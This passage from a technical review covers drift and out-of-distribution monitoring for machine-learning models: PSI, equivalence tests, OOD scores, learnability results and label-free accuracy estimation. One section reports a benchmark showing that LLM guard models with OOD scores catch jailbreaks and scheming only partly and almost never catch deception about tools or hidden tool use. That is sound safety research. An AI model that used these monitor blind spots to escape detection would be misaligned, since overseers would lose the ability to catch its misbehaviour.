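| 40% A, 60% B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 70% | 72% |
| 95% A, 5% B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 57.5% | 88.5% |
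| 80% A, 20% B, but accuracy on A falls to 80% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 76% |

A PSI alarm set at 0.1 or 0.2 would go off for the harmless 95/5 mix, and one set at 0.25 nearly would. The concept shift in the last row leaves every statistic at its no-change value. Changing the alarm level doesn't solve this problem. PSI is symmetric, so it would also be 0.72 for a model trained on the 40/60 mix and used on the 80/20 mix, even though that model's accuracy would rise from 72% to 84%.

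Harmless changes also occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. They even found a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

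To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the inputs that the old-or-new classifier most confidently marks as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. For the 40/60 mix, these would all be B inputs, and the accuracy of 60% would correctly indicate harm but exaggerate it. For the 95/5 mix, they would be A inputs, and the accuracy of 90% would suggest that the shift is harmless. The check fails if only the relation between input and answer has changed, because the classifier then can't tell new inputs from old ones.

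Another option is to test whether the model has become less certain of its answers. DataEval recommends this for ignoring irrelevant changes, but warns that it misses inputs on which the model is confident but wrong.

Retraining after every alarm isn't safe either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously from a stream of data. More correct alarms were associated with higher error in 12 of 29 set-ups and lower error in only two, although this result was sensitive to how the researchers defined a correct alarm.

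### When there is too much data

With enough data, a standard test will detect any difference, however small. Suppose the share of A inputs falls from 80% to 79%. This lowers the model's accuracy by 0.3 points, and PSI is only 0.0006. But in a batch of 100,000 inputs, the drop is nearly eight times the standard deviation expected from chance. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking, where 100,000 customers can be a normal workload. If the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would rebuild a model over such a small shift.

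One remedy is to use an effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues divide the change in each category's share by √(p_j(1 − p_j)), where p_j is the original share, and average the results with the original shares as weights. They suggest raising an alarm at 0.1. The slip to 79% A scores 0.025 and the move to 40% A scores 1. More crudely, one of DataEval's tests treats every batch as if it had at most 75 inputs, so that it ignores shifts smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

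A test can also allow for a tolerance by checking whether the distance between P and Q exceeds a margin θ, rather than whether they differ at all. This is called a robust test. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the distance is at least θ, and rejects it only if the data clearly indicate a smaller distance. Liu and Gandy (2026) developed equivalence tests for MMD in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. They point out that the absence of an alarm from an ordinary test does not prove similarity, because the batch may have been too small.

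The Royal Statistical Society recommends that developers evaluate whether a system is operating on data similar to its training data. An equivalence test could provide positive evidence of that similarity, unlike a monitor that has never raised an alarm. But someone still has to choose the margin θ. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test has a given chance of success, but this depends on the amount of data, not on how much loss in accuracy users would accept.

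### When there are too many tests

When nothing has changed, a monitor that tests 14 independent features at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 30 daily runs, it performs 420 tests and should produce about 21 false alarms.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be below 0.36% to count with 14 features, or below 0.012% with all 420 tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the features are related, but it also makes real shifts harder to detect. For a normally distributed statistic, the threshold for 420 tests is about 3.9 standard deviations instead of 2, so a shift has to be roughly twice as large to reach it.

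A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features the monitor flags. The usual procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5%/K, and flags that feature and all those before it. This suits someone who wants a list of features to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms. A monitor with no end date needs a sequential method because it has no fixed number of tests to divide by.

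PSI needs its own correction because its usual alarm levels ignore batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n in a batch of n inputs, or 0.18 for 50 inputs. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without any shift, using an alarm level of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms for other tests, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it, so they help little in judging the trade-off.

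Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better way to set the PSI level that triggers an alarm. They draw many samples of the same size as the batch from the reference proportions, calculate PSI for each, and use the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. With ten bins, this value would be roughly 0.34 for 50 inputs and 0.017 for 1,000. The false alarm rate is then 5%, as intended, but large batches will again trigger alarms for trivial changes.

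### Comparing feature attributions

A test could ignore more irrelevant changes if it accounted for how the model uses each feature. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues propose comparing feature attributions, estimates of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They use Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. For one prediction, the values sum to that prediction minus the model's average prediction. In a linear model with independent features, the value for feature i is a_i(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times its deviation from its mean.

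The method calculates attributions for a held-out set of familiar inputs and for the new batch, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model is using its features the same way as before.

In one experiment with simulated data, the correct answer was the product of two features plus noise. The correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2, while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 inputs in each sample, KS tests on the features detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but KS tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In another experiment, a feature with no bearing on the answer shifted. The KS test on that feature detected the shift, but the tests on the attributions and predictions did not.

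Mougan Navarro (2025) extends this work in a thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. One experiment varied the correlation between two features and measured how closely each monitor's score followed it. The attribution method's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.01 for KS tests on the inputs and 0.18 for an old-or-new classifier on the inputs. However, a simple measure of the change in the model's predictions reached 0.97. The comparison also left out MMD, which can detect changes in correlation.

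The advantage disappeared on real data when the shift was easier to see. Mougan Navarro trained income models on US census records that excluded one ethnic group, then added members of that group to the new data in growing proportions. Plain KS tests on the inputs tracked the size of the shift as well as the attributions did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

The attribution method is more useful for identifying which features account for a change. For models trained on Californian census records from 2014 and applied to other places in 2018, it found the largest difference in Puerto Rico and identified place of birth as the main reason. The thesis also used a survey of software developers, where the task was to predict pay. All of these data are tables with named columns, and Mougan and colleagues leave open whether the method would help with images or text.

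A change in attributions isn't necessarily harmful either. In the simulation with the product of two features, the rule that produced the correct answers never changed, so a model that had learned it would have stayed accurate. The method also can't detect concept shift without labels, because the attributions depend only on the inputs and the model.

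## Detecting single inputs unlike the training data

A test on a batch can show that a clinic's images have changed, but a doctor needs to know whether to rely on the model for a single patient's image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this question by trying to identify inputs from a population other than the training distribution before anyone acts on the model's predictions.

Developers first choose a score s(x) that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. They score, say, 1,000 familiar inputs held out of training and use the 950th-lowest score as the threshold λ. In use, the system scores each new input. If the score is below λ, the system shows the model's prediction. Otherwise it flags the input and either abstains or refers the case to a person. This threshold flags about 5% of familiar inputs, and developers can set it without any examples of unfamiliar ones.

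In the A/B example, group B inputs make up 20% of the training distribution, so they are not OOD and an ideal detector would accept all of them. It would raise no alarm while the mix moved from 80/20 to 40/60 and accuracy fell by 12 points. An image from a third scanner, group C, would be OOD if the training data included no images from that scanner.

### Four common scores

A neural network that classifies inputs first turns an input x into a list of numbers z, its features. It then turns the features into one number per class, f_1(x) to f_K(x), called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

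p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability the model assigns to any class: s(x) = 1 − max p(c | x). The score is high when no class has a high probability.

The energy score depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T),

where the temperature T is usually 1. Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one large logit and therefore have lower energy. Suppose a two-class model gives one input logits of 8 and 2, and another input logits of 3 and −3. The gap is 6 in both cases, so the MSP is 99.8% for both. The energies are about −8 and −3, so the second input looks less familiar.

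The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation:

s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an input 3 units from the average on the first scores 9, while an input 3 units from the average on the second scores only 1. Estimating Σ takes a lot of data, because with 1,000 features it contains about 500,000 different numbers. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that the method works well when the dataset is large enough.

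Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from z to the features of the k-th closest training example. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average. However, the system has to store the training features and search them for every new input. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new data, notes that this can take a lot of storage and computation for large datasets.

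### How detectors are graded

Researchers test a detector on a mix of familiar test inputs and inputs from a different dataset, which stand in for OOD inputs. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random familiar one, and it depends heavily on which dataset the researchers choose. For a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, handwritten digits are "far" OOD and easy to detect, while photographs of other objects are "near" OOD and much harder to detect.

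Confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap even when the two are easy to tell apart. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network had very high confidence in its answers for some of the clothes and low confidence for some oddly written digits.

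Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, which has two versions. One sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and reports the share of familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags. The other sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs the detector also accepts. Lower values are better in both versions.

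Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose the clinic processes 10,000 images, of which 1% come from scanner C. A detector catches 95% of the C images and flags 20% of the others. That makes 95 correct flags and 1,980 false ones, so 4.6% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the other images while still catching 95% of the C images.

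### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different population. Scores based on the logits, such as MSP and energy, measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. An OOD input can have ordinary features and a confident prediction, while an input from the training population can have unusual features and an uncertain prediction.

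In one demonstration, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

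The opposite error occurs with ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. The model's prediction is uncertain because it could name any of them, even though the photographs come from its training distribution. The logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when Li and colleagues used them to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

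A three-class network is an extreme case, and a network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn many more features. To test whether those features contain enough information to separate familiar inputs from OOD ones, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both kinds of input, whereas an ordinary detector gets no OOD examples. Even the oracles could not clearly separate the two on the harder OOD collections. A more flexible classifier might do better, since a linear one can only draw a flat boundary, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the remaining error irreducible. But a detector without any OOD examples is unlikely to outperform the oracles.

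Even when the features contain the information needed to distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones, many of them are irrelevant to that distinction and add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features varied most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best for a particular OOD collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average (on a scale where 100 is perfect). However, the directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for photographs of textures and for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing in advance what the OOD inputs will look like.

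How well a detector works on brain recordings also depends on how the data changed. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the signals were resampled or the channels shuffled. But the distance did consistently worse than guessing on signals put through a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies.

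Li and colleagues also tested 14 image networks on three OOD collections, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and the other logit-based scores accepted over 60%. At MSP's rate, the clinic's detector would flag about a third of the 100 images from scanner C and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones.

### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

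Larger models do better. With the same kind of threshold, MSP accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images for ResNet-50 and 56% for the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on internet-scale data. The energy score improved more, with the share accepted falling from 78% to 47%. But even for this model, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle. Detection also improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from that larger collection, so this pretraining can make the test easier.

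Another approach trains an ensemble of models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues object that such disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With enough familiar data, the models would all agree, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a related method, which estimates a range of plausible settings for a network's last layer. As they added familiar data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. They didn't test full ensembles in this experiment, so it is less direct evidence about those.

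In outlier exposure, developers include some OOD inputs in training and penalise the model for being confident about them. The training loss becomes

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar data + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where u gives every class the same probability and α sets the weight of the penalty. For a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this improved detection on most collections with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of the familiar classes. For a clinic with a new scanner, this could be a bad trade, because it would probably prefer a model that still works on the new images to one that learns to doubt them.

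Developers can also add a "none of these" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

A different kind of detector estimates the density p(x), which is how common inputs like x are in the training distribution, and flags inputs with low density. Li and colleagues point out that this ignores where the OOD inputs are. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values have mean 2 and the same spread. A detector with a perfect density estimate flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, because very low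 values are almost always familiar. But a developer who has only familiar data can't know whether OOD values will be high or low.

### When detection can work

Learning theory can identify which assumptions are enough to make detection possible. In the usual set-up, a learner sees samples only from the training distribution and must find a rule that separates it from an unseen OOD distribution. The learner must succeed for every pair of distributions in some permitted set. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is impossible in general. If the distributions overlap, for example, some inputs could have come from either, so no rule can be perfect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a later version of this work, argues that the conditions behind some of the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for success.

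Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that ruling out overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is not enough to make detection possible. Any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an input right next to a training example could still be OOD. Detection becomes possible if every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It will never accept an OOD input, and it will wrongly flag fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows.

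Garov and Chaudhuri worked out the results for several assumptions, all of which rule out overlap. The last column shows whether one can say in advance how many training examples are enough for a given accuracy:

| Further assumption | Can detection be learned? | Number of examples known in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
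| One of the two distributions has a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
| A convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region is limited in size |

These results are compatible with the failures that Li and colleagues found. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps only if it exists in the features that the detector uses. People can easily tell cats from dogs, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no such gap in its features. The required number of examples can also be impractically large. The detector needs training examples near most of the places where familiar inputs occur, and a grid with ten steps for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ cells. Real data usually occupy only a small part of such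 a grid, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than the theory guarantees.

### Detecting the model's errors instead

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging a detector by whether it rejects the model's wrong answers, regardless of where the inputs came from. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, and a perfect detector rejects all other inputs.

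Checking whether a network's answers are right avoids having to decide which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The photographs don't clearly leave the training distribution at any one step, but anyone with the labels can check each answer.

The two goals can also conflict. In the A/B example with 40% A and 60% B, a detector that treats every B input as unfamiliar flags 60% of all inputs. The model is right on 60% of those, so most of the flags reject a correct answer. The detector also misses every error on A, and these errors make up 4% of all inputs. A perfect error detector would flag only the 28% of inputs that the model gets wrong.

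Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in 54 combinations of network and out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. They found that very good OOD detection results could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by these results did not identify the best one for catching the model's errors. Detectors also worked better when fitted without the training examples that the model got wrong, because a detector fitted on those examples learns to treat them as normal.

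On this view, MSP looks more reasonable, because a model's uncertainty is closely related to whether its answer is wrong, even though it is a poor guide to where the input came from. Developers also use confidence to estimate average accuracy. MSP still fails when the model is confidently wrong, as with the dogs classified as trucks. The proposal improves how researchers grade detectors but gives the detectors no new information.

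In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapt OOD scores to language models by treating the choice of each next word or word fragment as a classification. They report strong accuracy at detecting hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) in reasoning tasks.

### Use in safety cases

Engineers who build autonomous vehicles and aircraft systems often have to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only the operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue that OOD detection can support a safety case throughout a system's life, both as a criterion for accepting the software and as a monitor during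 operation.

One example from the literature is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model might also fail to learn some sign because of how the developers tuned its training. A score that compares inputs with the training data could catch the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but there is no particular reason to expect it to catch a sign the model failed to learn because of tuning.

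*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate monitors for the operating conditions, for inputs unlike the training data, and for signs of error in the model itself. The paper applies this to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A monitor can use the aircraft's position or the weather to detect that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for, without needing an out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

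It is less clear how far such an argument can rely on a detector. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, says that methods for detecting anomalies in images have improved greatly, but that none can guarantee to detect all novelty. He suggests tracking the number of anomalies as an early sign of new ways a system could fail. This use is more modest and seems easier to defend. In the clinic example, over 95% of the flags were false, but if scanner C's share of the images rose from 1% to 10%, the number of flags per 1,000 images would rise from about 208 to 275. That increase is more than five times the standard deviation expected from chance.

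Dietterich also notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain, except in narrow applications. Anyone using these detectors on such a system therefore has to choose which inputs count as familiar.

### Language models

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that the training data of large language models are so broad that the boundary between familiar and OOD inputs has become blurry. Researchers usually compare new text with a narrower reference set rather than with all the training data. For instance, *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a model that summarises news articles and receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is OOD for that task even if the pretraining data included thousands of recipes.

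One common score is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or word fragments) w_1 to w_n, it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | earlier tokens) ).

Another is the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the text.

The most thorough test of these scores for safety monitoring is by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained safety classifiers, also called guard models, on a dataset that deliberately left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added the OOD scores to the guard model's score and measured how many unsafe conversations the combination caught, with a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. These are the results for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B,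 an openly available model with 9 billion parameters:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
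| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average improvement from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm, and from 31% to 39% for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. This gain is useful, especially since a small guard model with OOD detection matched or beat one 20 times larger without it. But the combination still caught almost none of the last three kinds. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens in a long exchange about tools hardly affect it. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because the five gave very similar scores.

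Adding the Mahalanobis distance also caused false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the detector's reference data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of unsafe conversations caught. This is encouraging, but a developer would have to notice each group of users missing from the reference data and check that its conversations were harmless.

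A high AUROC can also have a trivial cause. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested scores based on how a language model's activations change from layer to layer. One of them had an AUROC of 0.919 for separating spam from ordinary text messages. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, so the score had mostly been detecting length.

Another score ranked the groups in the wrong order. Saghir measured how far tweets were from a reference set of non-hateful tweets. After matching for length, the AUROC for hateful tweets was 0.444, so they tended to be closer to the reference than the non-hateful tweets they were compared with. The features still contained useful information, since a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with them. The hateful tweets had smaller distances because they were more alike. A group's average squared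 distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. If ordinary tweets are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, their average is 9. A group with its centre 2 units away and a spread of 1 averages 4 + 1 = 5.

Saghir's main model was small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the reversal did not occur in every case. On held-out spam, the same distance score had an AUROC of 0.742 after matching for length. A developer without labelled examples of the unfamiliar group could not tell whether the reversal had occurred.

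## Estimating current accuracy with few or no labels

Input tests and OOD scores measure how much new data differ from old data, but a hospital mostly needs to know how often its model is right. Before any new labels arrive, it has only the model, a labelled reference set and the new inputs. Several methods can estimate accuracy from these, but each works only if its assumptions about the shift hold.

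### Reweighting the reference set

Importance weighting is for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs has changed. It reuses the reference set but counts each input according to how much more common it has become:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the training and deployment distributions. The estimated accuracy is the total weight of the inputs that the model got right, divided by the total weight of all inputs.

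Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled images from the original mix. The model is right on 720 of the 800 A images and 120 of the 200 B images. Each A image gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each B image a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the estimate is

(0.5 × 720 + 3 × 120) / (0.5 × 800 + 3 × 200) = 720 / 1,000 = 72%,

which is the true deployment accuracy. The clinic didn't need any labels from deployment.

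Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 B images now carry 60% of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 500 labelled deployment images. If only 1% of the reference images had come from B, ten images would carry 60% of the weight and the effective sample size would be 28. With no B images, the method can't estimate accuracy on B.

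When inputs don't fall into clear groups, the old-or-new classifier can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs, an input with probability c of being new gets a weight of c/(1 − c). For B inputs, c is 0.75, which gives a weight of 3 as before. These estimates become unreliable when there are many features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an alternative that calculates weights only for slices of the data, much like groups A and B, that matter for the model's loss.

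Importance weighting fails if the relation between input and answer has changed. In the example where concept shift lowered accuracy on A from 90% to 75% without changing the mix, every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 84% although true accuracy is 72%. Faulty data cause the same problem. If the new scanner crops its images wrongly, the patient's diagnosis is the same but the image is no longer related to it in the same way. *Counterfactual Model Testing* tries to handle changes in population and data quality together, and notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

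### Why every method needs an assumption

Label shift requires different weights. The shadow in the earlier example appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Suppose a simple model diagnoses pneumonia whenever the shadow is present. In summer, when 5% of patients have pneumonia, the shadow appears on 13.5% of X-rays and the model is right 89.5% of the time. In the new batch, the shadow appears on 24% of X-rays.

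If this is label shift, the share π of patients with pneumonia must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20%. The model's accuracy is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%. If it is covariate shift, patients with the shadow have pneumonia as often as they did in summer, about 30%. Then 8% of all patients have pneumonia, and the model's accuracy is 82%. The new X-rays look the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which figure is right.

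*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even someone who knows the whole training distribution and the exact distribution of new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and answers. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. So no method works for every kind of shift. In cases like the one above, a method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift.

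Label-free estimates can still be useful despite this result, because a hospital often knows something about what changed. If it has just bought a scanner, covariate shift is a reasonable guess. But the assumption has to come from outside the unlabelled data.

### Average thresholded confidence

Another approach uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The simplest version estimates accuracy as the average confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose its average confidence is 90% on A and 60% on B, the same as its accuracy on each. Its average confidence in deployment is then 72%, which matches its accuracy there. But if its average confidence on B is 85%, the estimate is 87%, while accuracy is still 72%. Networks that are calibrated on their training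 distribution usually lose their calibration after a shift.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs less from the model:

1. Run the model on labelled data from the training distribution and count its errors.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled inputs.
4. Report the share with confidence below t as the new error rate.

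With 1,000 reference images and 160 errors, t lies just above the 160th-lowest confidence. If 280 of the next 1,000 images have confidence below t, the estimated accuracy is 72%. The confidence values don't have to be accurate, because the method only uses which side of t they fall on. Garg and colleagues also tested a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, which uses all the predicted probabilities.

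The share of reference inputs below the threshold t matches the overall error rate, but not necessarily the error rate in each group. In the A/B example, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if 10% of A inputs and 40% of B inputs fall below t. If 16% of each fall below t, the threshold fits the reference set just as well, but the estimate will stay at 84% whatever the mix of A and B.

In 2022, Garg and colleagues reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, across image and language datasets with natural and artificial shifts. They also noted that their theorem implies ATC must fail on some shifts.

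### Disagreement between models

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can reveal errors that the first model's confidence scores miss. If two models give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 40% of new inputs, their average error rate is at least 20%. But agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. They may even agree more after a shift if it pushes them towards the same wrong answer.

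*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor based on this idea. D3M raises an alarm when disagreement suggests that accuracy has fallen, but it doesn't estimate accuracy. It works in three stages.

During training, the developers replace the network's last layer with a Bayesian one. This layer produces a range of plausible logits for each input rather than a single set, and the model's ordinary prediction averages over this range.

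To calibrate the monitor, they draw 1,000 batches of familiar inputs held out of training. For each batch, they sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the plausible logits and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the ordinary predictions. This gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates under normal conditions.

In deployment, the monitor calculates the same maximum for a new batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the stored values, so the false alarm rate is about 10% when nothing has changed. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data, which may contain private records, and the calculation takes little compute.

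The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it excludes concept shift. Under this theory, the monitor fails if the alternatives already disagree with the model as much on familiar data as on new data. Alarms are then about as rare after a harmful shift as without one, however large the batches. Training a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

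Nguyen and colleagues also give a condition under which more disagreement guarantees lower accuracy, but no shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate in training and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs, and it is 0.4 in the A/B example. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the rate of disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The case for D3M therefore depends on its experiments.

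In D3M's theory, the alternatives are complete models that fit the training data, but the software simplifies this by sampling the answers for each input separately. With the settings Nguyen and colleagues used for patient records, the expected disagreement rate is then exactly one minus the model's average confidence. D3M is therefore close to a monitor of average confidence and is likely to miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

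They tested it on two sets of hospital data where accuracy was known to fall. One model predicted heart disease for patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then received patients from Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach. The other was a tumour detector for Camelyon17, the tissue images on which accuracy varied so much at a new hospital. These are the shares of batches that set off an alarm, with false alarm levels of 10%:

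| Monitor | Heart disease: 10 patients | 20 | 50 | Tumours: 10 images | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron (retrains models to disagree) | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
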